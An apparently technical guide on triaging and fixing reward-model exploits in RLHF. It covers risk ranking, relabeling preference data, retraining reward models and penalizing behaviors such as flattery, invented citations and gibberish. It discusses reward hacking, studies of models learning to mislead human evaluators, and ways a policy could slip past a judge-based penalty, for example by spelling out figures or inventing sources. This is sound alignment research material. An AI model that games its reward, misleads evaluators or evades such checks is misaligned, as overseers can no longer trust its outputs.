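Engineers and security teams have used rankings like this for decades. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways a product or process could fail. Traditionally, they rate each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three ratings to get a "risk priority number" between 1 and 1,000.

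The usual criticism is that such ratings are ordinal. They put failures in order, but an 8 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 4. Suppose a team rates flattery 4 for severity, 7 for occurrence and 8 for detection, and rates invented citations 8, 3 and 8. The products are 224 and 192, so flattery comes first. Another team gives the same ratings, except that it rates the severity of flattery 3. Its products are 168 and 192, so invented citations come first. Both teams consider invented citations more severe than flattery, and an ordinal scale gives no reason to prefer a 3 or a 4 for flattery.

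The ranking rule avoids this problem only if the harm figures are real ratios. Replacing the harms of 1, 10, 200 and 300 with ratings of 1, 2, 4 and 5 would put the "Okay" opening first with 0.57, flattery second with 0.48, and invented citations third with 0.05. The ratings keep the severity order but remove nearly all of the difference in harm between an irritating habit and a false source.

In software security, severity and likelihood have separate scores. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will use the flaw within the next 30 days. The original version of EPSS covered the year after the flaw's publication. CVSS corresponds roughly to the harm column and EPSS to the chance of reaching an exploit.

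Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), who introduced the second score in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, warn against multiplying the two scores because CVSS is ordinal and the product has no clear meaning. They suggest reading the scores side by side. Flaws that are both severe and likely to be attacked come first, flaws that are neither come last, and the rest need judgment. This advice is sound, but it would leave all five invented exploits to judgment, because none is both very harmful and likely to be common, and none is both harmless and rare. Multiplying is more useful for a developer who can estimate harm on a ratio scale.

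In their test sample, fixing every flaw with a CVSS severity score of 7 or more took 2,773 fixes and caught 63% of the flaws that attackers went on to use. Ranking flaws by their predicted probability of being used caught the same share with 1,091 fixes.

A more recent comparison, *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026), is less one-sided. It ranked 38,368 flaws published in 2025 by EPSS and by CVSS, using scores from 30 days after each flaw's publication, and took the top 5% of each ranking. Of the 40 flaws that later entered a US government catalog of exploited vulnerabilities, the EPSS list included 16 and the CVSS list included 5, while 21 were on neither. In the next quarter, which had only 11 such flaws, the CVSS list included 4 and the EPSS list included 3.

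So many flaws scored exactly 9.8 that the tie-breaking rule, which favored earlier publication, filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the CVSS list. In the later quarter, a different rule could have reversed the result. A catalogue of forty exploits with harm rated from 1 to 5 would have the same problem, and the order in which the exploits were entered could decide which ones get attention.

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson et al., 2025) compared four scoring systems on 600 flaws in Microsoft products and found very little agreement among them. It also criticizes EPSS because fewer than 20% of the exploited flaws it studied ever had a predicted probability above 50% before the government listed them. A 50% threshold is a harsh test for rare events. In the 2019 data, the median prediction was 5.7% for flaws that attackers used and 0.7% for the others, so a flaw with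 a prediction of 6% deserved attention even though it would probably never be used. Likewise, a developer shouldn't dismiss an exploit just because the production run probably won't find it, since even invented citations, at the top of the table, have only a 20% chance of being found.

Severity scores are weak in a different way, because they rest on opinion. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* describes the third version of CVSS as based on expert judgment and notes that critics have found features of its equation unintuitive and unjustified. Version 4 uses a lookup table that, according to CERT/CC's *CVSS v4*, sorts flaws by six sets of characteristics. The scores in the table are still opinions, but anyone can look up the score for a combination and object to it.

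The US cybersecurity agency CISA uses a decision tree with no numerical score. Koscinski and colleagues explain that the result depends on whether attackers are already using a flaw, how much control it gives them, whether they can automate the attack, and how it would affect essential services and public well-being. Each flaw gets one of four labels, from "Track" to "Act". Irreversible harm to the public makes the last factor high, whatever the effect on services. A triage team could adopt a similar override, so that any exploit capable of irreversible harm gets a human review even if its priority is low. Otherwise, a tiny and badly estimated probability could put a potentially disastrous exploit at the bottom of the list.

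Estimates also go out of date. Martinuz and Ceravolo describe a flaw whose EPSS score rose from 0.035 a week after publication to 0.638 at 30 days, before it entered the government catalog. A change in the KL coefficient or the mix of prompts could change the estimate for an exploit in the developer's catalog just as much, so the developer should redo the ranking whenever the plan for the production run changes.

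The entry that does the most harm isn't always the best one to start with. Jacobs and colleagues point out that their scores don't account for how much work a repair takes, and neither does the ranking rule. Suppose one remedy would remove 80% of the harm from invented citations in eight days, another half of the harm from flattery in twelve days, and a third 90% of the harm from "Okay" openings in one day. The harm removed per day is 0.30 for citations, 0.10 for flattery and 0.51 for "Okay". The team should spend the first day on the "Okay" opening, although it ranks fourth by harm, and then turn to the citations.

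## Relabeling the preference data

If raters prefer something the developer's standard forbids, collecting more of their votes will only teach the reward model that flaw more precisely. Suppose raters choose the response with an invented percentage 60% of the time. With 100 comparisons, the estimated log-odds of that choice would be about 0.41, with a margin of error of 0.40, so the reward model might barely pick up the preference. With 10,000 comparisons, the margin shrinks to 0.04, and the reward model learns the flaw almost exactly. In *relabeling*, the developer keeps the prompts and responses but replaces the votes with new judgments, then retrains the reward model.

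The usual accuracy test won't show that a dataset needs relabeling. Developers test a reward model on recorded choices held back from training, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that held-back choices from the same raters contain the same bias. Learning to favor invented percentages will therefore raise a reward model's score on this test.

Relabeling helps much less with reward model error, because the same raters would mostly vote the same way again. For an exploit like gibberish, the dataset may contain no relevant pairs to relabel.

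### Ways to get new labels

The cheapest way to relabel the data is to ask the original raters again with better instructions. This is suited to flaws that came from the guidelines, where adding one line about unsourced figures may be enough. It won't help if the raters can't tell whether a figure is false.

Experts can often tell, but they cost more, and their labels reflect their own tastes in tone and length as well as their knowledge. A developer who wants just their knowledge should ask them only about pairs that require it.

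The developer can also give ordinary raters aids such as search results or a language model's critique of each response. The raters still choose which response is better, but they may accept mistakes in these aids.

Flipping labels by rule requires no new judgments. A program finds the pairs in which the response with the feature was preferred and swaps their labels. This works when the rule determines which response is better, such as when only one of two solutions to an arithmetic problem reaches the right answer, but it works badly for features such as lists, which can appear in good answers.

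### Choosing the pairs

The pairs to relabel are those in which only one response has the feature. If a dataset has 30,000 pairs and 12% of them meet this condition, 3,600 pairs need relabeling. Getting three expert votes on each pair requires 10,800 judgments, which takes 540 hours of expert time at three minutes per judgment.

Suppose also that the response with the feature won 65.5% of these pairs, as lists did in the Skywork data. It won 2,358 pairs and lost 1,242, so the log-odds are log(2,358/1,242) = 0.64. Lowering that rate to 50% would take a net change of 558 labels and reduce the log-odds to zero.

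Zero log-odds is the right target only if the feature never accompanies a better answer. If the experts uphold 1,900 of the wins, overturn the other 458, and overturn 80 of the losses, answers with the feature win 1,980 pairs, or 55%, and the log-odds are 0.20. To reach 50%, the developer would have to overturn another 180 wins that the experts endorsed, which would train the reward model to give good answers lower scores for containing lists.

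Flipping every win would do far more damage. The feature would never win, so the reward model would learn to penalize it as heavily as training allows. In this example, 81% of the flips would contradict the experts.

Relabeling only the wins would take 7,074 judgments and save a third of the cost, but every mistake by the expert majority would then lower the feature's selection rate. If the original labels were all correct and the majority were wrong on 8% of pairs, relabeling only the wins would lower the rate from 65.5% to 60%. Relabeling all 3,600 pairs would lower it to 63%, because mistakes on the losses would partly offset mistakes on the wins.

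A pilot is a better way to save money. If three experts judged each of 300 randomly chosen pairs, their 900 judgments would show how often experts prefer the response with the feature, to within about 5 percentage points. If that rate is about the same as the original raters', relabeling the remaining pairs would hardly change the average preference for the feature in the data.

Even when the labels are correct, the preference data can contain a spurious correlation. If the better answers also tend to contain lists, the reward model can learn to reward the lists instead of whatever made the answers better. Separating the effect of lists from that of content requires new pairs, such as synthetic ones added during retraining.

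### Whether new raters can see the flaw

Relabeling assumes that the new raters will notice what the old ones missed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge a model's answers before and after it trains on human feedback or an imitation of that feedback. One 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and another model wrote programs.

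For the stories, 35 evaluators with experience in reading and question answering had three minutes per question and could consult the text. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run the code. Each model's correctness barely changed with training, but people approved of its output more often.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
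|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than guessing, and extra votes would not help. If each vote were independently wrong 58.5% of the time, the majority of three would be wrong 63% of the time.

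A later review of the code casts doubt on the cause of these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the reward models for the story task never received the stories. The policy received only short extracts, and GPT-4o classified about 86% to 88% of the questions as unanswerable from them. Training could therefore reward persuasive arguments but had little way to reward correct ones. The original study's first author replied that judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either.

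Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, the full stories and other fixes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the reward rise at the expense of accuracy. They did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the human evaluation.

The 2024 study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It is better evidence about the evaluators, whatever made the policy persuasive, because they accepted most of the policy's wrong answers after it was trained, even with the stories in front of them. They also accepted 30% to 47% of its wrong outputs before training, so a relabeling panel could struggle with ordinary responses too.

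Before paying for 10,800 judgments, a developer can test the panel by planting known flaws, such as a false percentage, in a few hundred sound responses and counting how often the new raters choose the clean version. If they do so only 60% of the time, a majority of three would still be wrong on 35% of pairs, and the developer should try different raters or give the current ones more help.

### When experts disagree

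Experts may see a flaw and still disagree about how much it matters. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 model responses to invented mental health prompts. After a 90-minute session to align their use of a shared rubric, the psychiatrists rated the responses on its eight five-point scales.

Agreement was poor on every scale. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses on suicide and self-harm than about responses on ADHD.

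On the scale for boundaries and disclaimers, one psychiatrist rated 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Of the 170 responses that a second psychiatrist rated 4, the first rated 163 a 2. According to interviews, the first psychiatrist gave a high rating only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The second was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

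These figures probably overstate the problem for relabeling, where raters only choose the better of two responses. A strict rater and a lenient one can give very different ratings and still prefer the same response. The study didn't collect direct comparisons, but four models each answered 90 prompts and the ratings are public. If all four answered the same prompts, anyone could derive up to 540 comparisons from the ratings and check how often the psychiatrists agree.

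Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would resolve such disagreements, since one expert would have to give up a defensible clinical philosophy. They also object to averaging, because the result may match no expert's judgment. In a relabeling project, though, the developer can decide whether a response must say that it comes from an AI and ask all the experts to apply that rule. The experts can apply the rule consistently without agreeing with it, but the developer is then responsible for it.

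Other studies suggest that agreement depends on the question. *VERA-MH* (2026) reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 among clinicians who used a narrower safety rubric arranged as a sequence of questions. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts judging emotional support reached 0.80 on how soothing a reply was but only 0.40 on how far it endorsed the user. The 0.40 comes from 60 replies, and the plausible range is 0.04 to 0.64. Endorsing the user is closer to flattery than soothing them is, so experts may find sycophancy especially hard to relabel consistently.

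### Help from a model

OpenAI trained CriticGPT, mostly on code in which contractors had planted bugs, to point out errors in other models' answers. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases they found a problem that substantially lowered its rating. Without critiques, a second rater marked "flawless" answers that low 6% of the time.

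The difference overstates how much the critiques helped people judge. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, which were probably worse than average, while the 6% seems to cover "flawless" answers in general. Some reviewers may also have believed in bugs that the critic made up. But flagging is still useful for deciding what to review first. McAleese and colleagues found that reviewers were more likely to catch a problem when they started with the answers whose critiques scored highest, and a relabeling team could order its pairs the same way.

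They did not train a policy on the revised ratings. They warn that critics may introduce consistent new biases into labels, which could make training worse.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared how well people and a model with a search engine checked 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses. The model was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people. On the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Using human votes for those sentences and the model's answers for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

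Showing people the evidence the model had found raised the total to 91.3%, which implies about 85% accuracy on the 280 hard sentences. Showing them the model's verdict and confidence as well made them rely on the model too much. In a separate fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) also found that showing people a model's predictions added almost nothing beyond letting the model decide selected cases alone.

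For invented percentages, a developer could let a model label the pairs on which it is confident and have people label the rest using search results without a verdict. If people labeled 15% of the 3,600 pairs, the share in the Gemini experiment, three votes on each would take 1,620 judgments instead of 10,800. This plan would be risky for flattery because the language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested strongly preferred gushing replies and could be confidently wrong. Search results may also become less useful over time, since Jain and colleagues found that evidence stopped helping raters as they gained practice, while more leading kinds of assistance began to make them less accurate.

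### Raters' working conditions

If fatigue or distress shaped the original labels, having the same people relabel the pairs under the same conditions would reproduce the flaw. Hiring more people from the same workplaces may not help much. In an illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between raters in the same group is 0.1. Their votes are about as informative as those of 48 independent raters.

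Their audit framework had not been tested on data as of the version dated September 30, 2026. That version lists five predictions and a planned pilot. The most direct prediction is that raters increasingly prefer unconditionally validating replies as their exposure to distressing material grows. Testing it requires individual rating histories, which companies don't publish.

The planned pilot uses three public checkpoints of a single model to test whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable. GPT-4o judged the new comparisons for that model's preference training, so even a positive result would provide little evidence about strained human raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that the pilot can't show what caused any difference in style.

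A developer who employs raters could run a more direct test by randomly assigning similar pairs to the start or the end of a shift. If the preference for validating replies rose from 50% at the start to 60% at the end, a test with about 400 votes at each time would detect the rise about four times in five. If the test found a rise, the pairs that raters originally judged late in their shifts would be the ones to relabel first.

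## Retraining the reward model

Relabeling can't correct a high score for gibberish if the preference data contain no gibberish. The raters' judgment is sound, but the reward model lacks comparisons in which gibberish is the rejected response. The developer can create such comparisons, add them to the recorded preferences and train the reward model again.

Retraining suits reward model error because a more accurate fit can bring the reward model's gap m only as far as the raters' gap h. In the earlier example of invented percentages, a perfect fit would remove most of the departure from the standard if raters dislike the percentages, but less than a third of it if raters favor them.

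A developer could go further by adding pairs in which the response with the percentage is always labeled worse, whatever the raters think. Those labels would come from the standard rather than the raters, so this is relabeling by rule, with the same dangers.

### Building pairs from a catalogue

A catalogue entry supplies a description of the exploit and examples of it. There are at least three ways to turn these into training pairs:

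- Take a matched pair and mark the version without the exploit as preferred.
- Take a recorded pair in which neither response shows the exploit, and have a language model add it to the rejected response. The original winner still wins.
- Take a response from the probing run that shows the exploit, and pair it with a better response to the same prompt.

Matched pairs change the reward model the most per example. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a pair changes the scores in proportion to the probability that the reward model gave to the wrong answer. If invented figures add 1.1 points, the reward model gives the wrong answer in a matched pair a 75% chance. If the winner of a recorded pair leads by 3 points, adding the figures to the loser cuts the lead to 1.9, and the wrong answer still has only a 13% chance. The matched pair therefore changes the scores almost six times as much.

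The drawback of matched pairs is that somebody has to decide which response wins. This is easy for gibberish but takes votes for something like lists. Editing the rejected response of a recorded pair avoids new votes, as long as the edit doesn't improve the response so much that it deserves to win. He et al. therefore keep a pair only if the edit succeeded and the preferred response is still better in substance.

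### How retraining can teach a new shortcut

If an exploit appears only in losing responses, the reward model can always improve its fit by penalizing the exploit harder. In the relabeling example, 3,600 pairs had a list in exactly one of the two responses, and the response with the list won 2,358 of them. Adding about 1,100 pairs in which the list loses would lower the lists' win rate to 50%. Adding 10,000 would lower it to 17% (log-odds of −1.56), and the reward model could then penalize lists much more strongly than it previously rewarded them.

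One precaution is to include the feature in some of the better responses too. If half of the new pairs have the list in the better response and half in the worse one, the list no longer predicts which response is better, and the reward model has to rely on the content.

Raters may have a real preference about the feature, so the right balance isn't always half and half. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used measurement to set the balance for a related problem. It found that reward models overrate the responses of certain language models, compared with how those models fare in people's votes on Chatbot Arena. The researchers shifted the scores of one overrated model's responses by a constant, chosen so that the model's predicted win rate matched the rate implied by the votes. They then used the shifted scores to choose the winners of about 20,000 new pairs and retrained the reward model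 on those pairs.

A developer could adapt this method to an exploit. If the reward model predicts that responses with invented figures win 75% of matched pairs, but raters choose them in 60%, the developer would subtract about 0.7 from the reward of every response with invented figures before labeling new pairs of ordinary responses. Zhu and colleagues did not test this use.

If a language model rewrites only the losing responses, the reward model may learn to penalize the rewriter's phrasing instead of the exploit. Rewriting the winning ones as well, as Reber and colleagues did to measure effects, should prevent this.

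### Tests on the reward model alone

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried retraining on the five features they had measured. For each feature, they took Skywork pairs in which neither response showed it and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. They then fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs. For lists and jargon, they mixed in 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena to limit drift from normal data.

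Across the five features, the average miscalibration rate fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The improvement was very uneven:

| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
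| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Vagueness and jargon account for all of the average gain. The slight rise for lists fits the earlier tests. Those tests found no clear error to fix, so the new pairs for lists taught the models to disagree with people.

Even before retraining, the reward models favored sycophancy slightly less than the voters did, and retraining reduced that preference further. This is overcorrection if the goal is to match the votes, but a developer whose standard forbids flattery might welcome it.

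The gains may also be overstated, because GPT-4o wrote both the training pairs and the test pairs from the same rewriting instructions. The reward models may have learned to recognize GPT-4o's way of adding jargon, so jargon from another source would be a harder test.

Retraining on a pool of 1,500 pairs covering length, jargon and vagueness worked about as well as treating each feature separately, and lowered the score on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, by about 0.9%. Several catalogue entries can therefore share one round of retraining. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy against any of the retrained reward models.

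He and colleagues start from suspected exploits that their explainer finds, rather than a fixed list of features. They inject each one into rejected responses from the Skywork collection and fine-tune the reward model on the pairs that pass the filter. They report that the retrained model shows less reward hacking than the original on two benchmarks built to expose it, and that it largely keeps its general judging ability. The explainer's training data included the Bharadwaj pairs and another collection of known exploits, so the search is partly guided by exploits already known. The benchmark results also don't show how well the retrained model would resist a policy trained to raise its scores.

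### Policies trained against the new model

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, did train policies. Their method, REFORM, uses the reward model to find its own mistakes:

1. Select the 5% of training pairs that the reward model gets right with the most confidence, since earlier work suggests that these influence it most.
2. For each pair, write a good response that scores badly. A policy trained on the preferences proposes its five likeliest next tokens (words or parts of words), and the search picks one that lowers the score while keeping the text likely.
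3. Write a bad response that scores well by doing the reverse, with a policy trained on flipped labels.
4. Keep the responses that the reward model ranks on the wrong side of the original pair, add them to the data with the correct label, and retrain from scratch.

The additions enlarged the datasets by about a tenth. RRM, a rival method that adds pairs using responses to other prompts, made them eight times as large. Pathmanathan and Huang then altered test responses by padding, repetition, misspelling and capitalization. On average, REFORM's choices were more robust to these changes than those of the original reward model or RRM, though not for capitalization. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 68.75% to 67.01% on one dataset and from 63.28% to 62.69% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, too few to distinguish either drop from noise.

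Fine-tuning the existing reward model on the new REFORM pairs, instead of retraining it from scratch, reduced its accuracy to 51.51%, barely better than guessing. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned without such damage, perhaps because their pairs kept an ordinary good response as the winner, while every REFORM pair contradicts the model's current ranking. Combining old and new data is safer.

Policies trained with the REFORM model were about as readable as those trained with the original, and Gemini rated them slightly less harmful. But the reinforcement learning run used early stopping, so it didn't test what happens under hard optimization.

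One reason to run that test is that some of the responses REFORM marks as preferred are refusals full of typing errors. In one sample, a garbled refusal to suggest a shampoo prank scores −3.6, and the new label places it above a fluent suggestion of dirt or cat litter. A reward model trained this way may learn to tolerate garbled text. Pathmanathan and Huang raise this worry and reply that the KL constraint keeps the policy close to a model that writes cleanly. That reply is reasonable for a cautious production run, but a probing run with β = 0 has no KL constraint.

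Bukharin and colleagues provide the best evidence for retraining, because they trained policies long enough to see when quality declined. They added about 1,000 preference pairs to the original data and trained a new reward model from scratch. In each pair, the rejected response came from their adversarial policy, and the preferred response was an ordinary one from the starting model with an above-average score.

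On real preference data, policies trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against a standard one. They were also more stable than policies trained with RRM or with ensembles of reward models. The judges were two large language models and a separate reward model, which could share some of the target's blind spots. In the synthetic setup, where a gold model defines quality, the best score improved only slightly, and most of the benefit was that scores declined later and more gradually. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the adversarial responses were too similar, so the reward model overfitted to them.

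### A retrained model that still failed

Baldo and colleagues ran the experiment closest to triage. They had a list of twenty exploits from training a counseling policy, along with thousands of responses that showed them. For each prompt, they picked a preferred response that showed none of the twenty and scored above the 75th percentile on the original reward model. They paired it with a response to the same prompt that showed at least one. They added the resulting 15,000 or so pairs to the original 30,000 or so and trained a new reward model.

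The new model's test accuracy was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the old one. When they trained a policy against it, the reward rose throughout, while the score on MindEval, the outside counseling benchmark, again rose and then fell. They describe the new model's exploits as "mostly different" from the old one's. This would be *bias substitution*, in which suppressing one exploit shifts optimization to another.

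The two lists overlap more than that description suggests. At least six of the fifteen entries on the new list describe habits from the first, including restating the patient's words before a question and explaining the clinical rationale for a suggestion. "Stacked multi-part questions" is on both lists under the same title. So the retraining seems to have failed to remove some of the habits it targeted, and new ones also appeared. The comparison is rough, though, because the second list comes from a run that also penalized exploits as it found them and used a corrected filter for new entries. The comparison also doesn't show how common each habit was.

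One new entry, "Excessive brevity as false naturalness," appears to be a shortcut that the retraining itself taught. It covers replies such as "Night." that end a conversation without warmth. At least a dozen of the original twenty entries describe added length as a flaw, so responses that avoided all twenty were probably shorter than average. A reward model trained to score those responses higher could have learned to favor short replies. Comparing the average lengths of winning and losing responses before training would have exposed this risk.

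Using the old reward model's scores to choose the preferred responses limits the experiment in two ways. First, a response can avoid all twenty listed exploits and still score highly because of an unlisted one. The new pairs, which make up a third of the training data, would then reward that exploit. Second, no psychologist judged whether the preferred responses were better.

Second, the reward model may have learned little from many of the pairs. If the rejected responses were spread evenly over the range of scores, the old reward model would already have ranked the preferred response higher in seven of every eight pairs. The true share is probably lower, because the listed habits tend to raise scores. Zhu and colleagues ran a control for this problem by retraining five reward models on pairs labeled by each model's own uncorrected scores, and the gains were small or absent. For a Skywork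 model, these pairs raised the score on a benchmark's chat questions from 68.7 to 68.9, while pairs with corrected labels raised it to 73.9.

The experiment therefore shows that a large set of targeted pairs can fail. It doesn't show that pairs chosen by psychologists would fail too.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Losing responses in the new pairs | Compared with | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
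| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Rejected responses edited to show one feature | Original models | Votes on matched pairs | Clear gains for vagueness and jargon only |
| He and colleagues | Rejected responses edited to show a suspected exploit | Original model | Benchmarks | Less reward hacking reported |
| Pathmanathan and Huang | Original rejected responses, and bad responses with high scores | Original model and RRM | Altered test pairs, and policies trained with early stopping | More robust on average, policies as good or slightly better |
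| Bukharin and colleagues | Adversarial responses with high scores | Standard model, ensembles and RRM | Long policy training | Two to three times as many steps of improvement |
| Baldo and colleagues | Policy responses that show a listed exploit | Original model | Long policy training | Quality still rose and then fell |

Only the last two studies trained policies long enough to test the remedy under sustained optimization. Bukharin and colleagues measured how long a policy keeps improving, while Baldo and colleagues asked whether it eventually declines. Their results are compatible because a reward model can prolong improvement without preventing an eventual decline. The first measure is more useful for triage, since production runs have a limited length. If quality used to peak at step 80 and now peaks at step 200, a run of 150 steps no longer reaches the decline.

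Gibberish in the middle of a response is always bad, so a reward model can learn to reject it without losing anything of value. The counseling habits, however, are close to good practice. A brief restatement, for example, can show a patient that the counselor has listened. If the psychologists who made the original labels liked some of these habits, the reward model had learned a real preference, and the new pairs contradicted 30,000 existing ones without the psychologists' agreement.

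Another difference is how the pairs were chosen. Bukharin and colleagues used only responses from their adversarial search, so nearly every pair corrected a mistake. This may be why 1,000 of their pairs helped more than 15,000 pairs did in the counseling experiment, although the tasks and models were too different for a direct comparison. A developer could easily test this explanation by scoring the new pairs with the old reward model, having people confirm the labels of the pairs it gets wrong, and training only on those.

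### Repeated rounds

Retraining the reward model once fixes the exploits that one policy found. The next policy optimizes against the retrained reward model and may produce text that neither the old nor the new comparisons cover. In *iterated RLHF*, developers therefore repeat the whole cycle of training a policy, collecting new comparisons of its responses, and retraining the reward model on old and new data.

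Bukharin and colleagues automated this process, using adversarial responses instead of new human comparisons. After each retraining, they searched the new reward model for exploits and added what they found to the training data. Two rounds gave the best policies, and further rounds brought minimal gains. By then their search no longer found exploits, so they stopped. This is only weak evidence that none remained, because another search method might still find some.

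The two rounds tripled the compute used for training. A standard run took 224 GPU-hours, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy, and each extra round took another 224. Triage adds human work to every round, since each new reward model needs its own catalogue. Baldo and colleagues cite the resources retraining requires as a reason to penalize exploits during policy training instead.

A sensible stopping rule would be to train a policy with the number of steps and β planned for production, and stop retraining the reward model if an independent measure of quality is still rising at the end of the run. Retraining until a probing run reveals no exploits would take much more work and might never succeed.

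Fresh human comparisons in each round would correct the reward model on the text that policies now produce, but they would also bring in the raters' current mistakes. Evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues accepted more wrong answers after the model had trained on feedback, so later rounds could contain worse labels than the first. Even if the labels stayed equally good, retraining removes exploits that raters reject and keeps those they like, so a growing share of the catalogue's remaining entries would be flaws in the raters' preferences, which another round can't fix.

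## Penalizing a specific behavior

If raters like an exploit, further labeling by the same raters won't remove it, but a penalty can. The developer leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts points during policy training whenever a response shows the unwanted behavior. If invented figures add 1.1 points to a response's score, subtracting 1.1 cancels the advantage, whether it came from reward model error or from the raters' preferences.

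A penalty doesn't improve the reward model. If the developer later uses the model without the penalty, for example to choose the best of several drafts, it will again give higher scores to drafts with invented figures. A penalty also suppresses behavior that deserves its score just as effectively, such as the lists in the earlier example, which the raters preferred and which were better by the standard. The developer therefore needs to know the standard's preference s to set a penalty, but doesn't need to know the raters' preference h.

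### Three forms of penalty

The simplest penalty is a fixed charge for each token, which discourages long answers:

training reward = score − λ × (number of tokens)/100

With λ = 4, the length penalty subtracts 8 points from a 200-token reply. The penalty takes almost no compute, but it lowers the reward as much for a necessary warning as for padding of the same length.

Another form of penalty subtracts a feature's estimated contribution from the score. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) gives a general version. The developer fits a regression on a fixed set of scored responses to predict the score from several features at once, such as length, flattery and stated confidence. If 100 extra tokens go with 0.9 more points when the other features stay the same, the repaired reward is the score minus 0.9 per 100 tokens. Repeating the regression on the same responses with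 the repaired reward would give length a coefficient of exactly zero and leave the other coefficients unchanged. On different responses, length might still affect the repaired reward.

Some behaviors are too subtle for a program to count, such as crediting a patient with an insight the patient never expressed. For these, a language model reads each response and judges whether it fits a written description of the behavior. If it does, training subtracts a fixed amount from the reward.

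A judge that makes few mistakes can still fail, because training rewards whatever the judge misses. Suppose 2% of the reference policy's responses contain invented figures, and the judge catches all of them except the one in twenty that spells the number out in words. An invented figure raises the reward by 1.1, and the penalty cancels that gain only in the responses the judge catches. At β = 0.1, the odds rule predicts that spelled-out invented figures will rise from 0.1% of responses to 98%. At β = 0.7, they would reach only about 0.5%.

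A policy could also exploit the wording of the description. The catalogue entry covers exact figures with no named source, so a policy could avoid the penalty by inventing a source. The penalty would then replace unsourced figures with invented citations, which did the most harm per occurrence of the five exploits ranked earlier.

### The smallest sufficient penalty

The right number of points to subtract depends on the goal. Shapira and colleagues work it out for agreement with false beliefs, with the goal that training shouldn't make such agreement more common than it was in the reference policy. Many policies would meet this goal, including one that never agrees with anybody. They choose the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the one that training would have produced without a penalty. They prove that subtracting a constant from the score of every agreeing response leads to exactly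 that policy. With β as the KL coefficient, the constant for a given prompt is:

penalty = max(0, β × log(M₁/M₀))

As before, M₁ and M₀ are the averages of e^(score/β) over the reference policy's agreeing and correcting responses, and training without a penalty multiplies the odds of agreement by M₁/M₀. Subtracting λ points from the score of every agreeing response multiplies the odds by a further e^(−λ/β), and the two factors cancel when λ = β × log(M₁/M₀). If M₀ is larger than M₁, training already reduces agreement and the penalty is zero.

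If agreement always adds 0.20 to the score, the penalty is 0.20. If the gain varies, the average gain can be a poor estimate of the penalty needed. In the earlier example, agreeing answers scored 0.97 lower than correcting ones on average, but 1% of the agreeing answers scored very high. The formula gives no penalty at β = 1 and a penalty of 1.54 points at β = 0.1.

"Minimal" here means that the penalty disturbs the rest of training as little as possible. It changes the split between agreeing and correcting responses but preserves the relative odds of responses within each group. The penalty doesn't minimize sycophancy. If the reference policy agrees with 40% of false beliefs and training would have raised that share, the penalized policy will also agree with 40%. A developer who wants less agreement needs a larger penalty. In the 0.20 example, the odds rule implies that reducing agreement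 from 10% to 2% at β = 0.1 takes a penalty of about 0.37.

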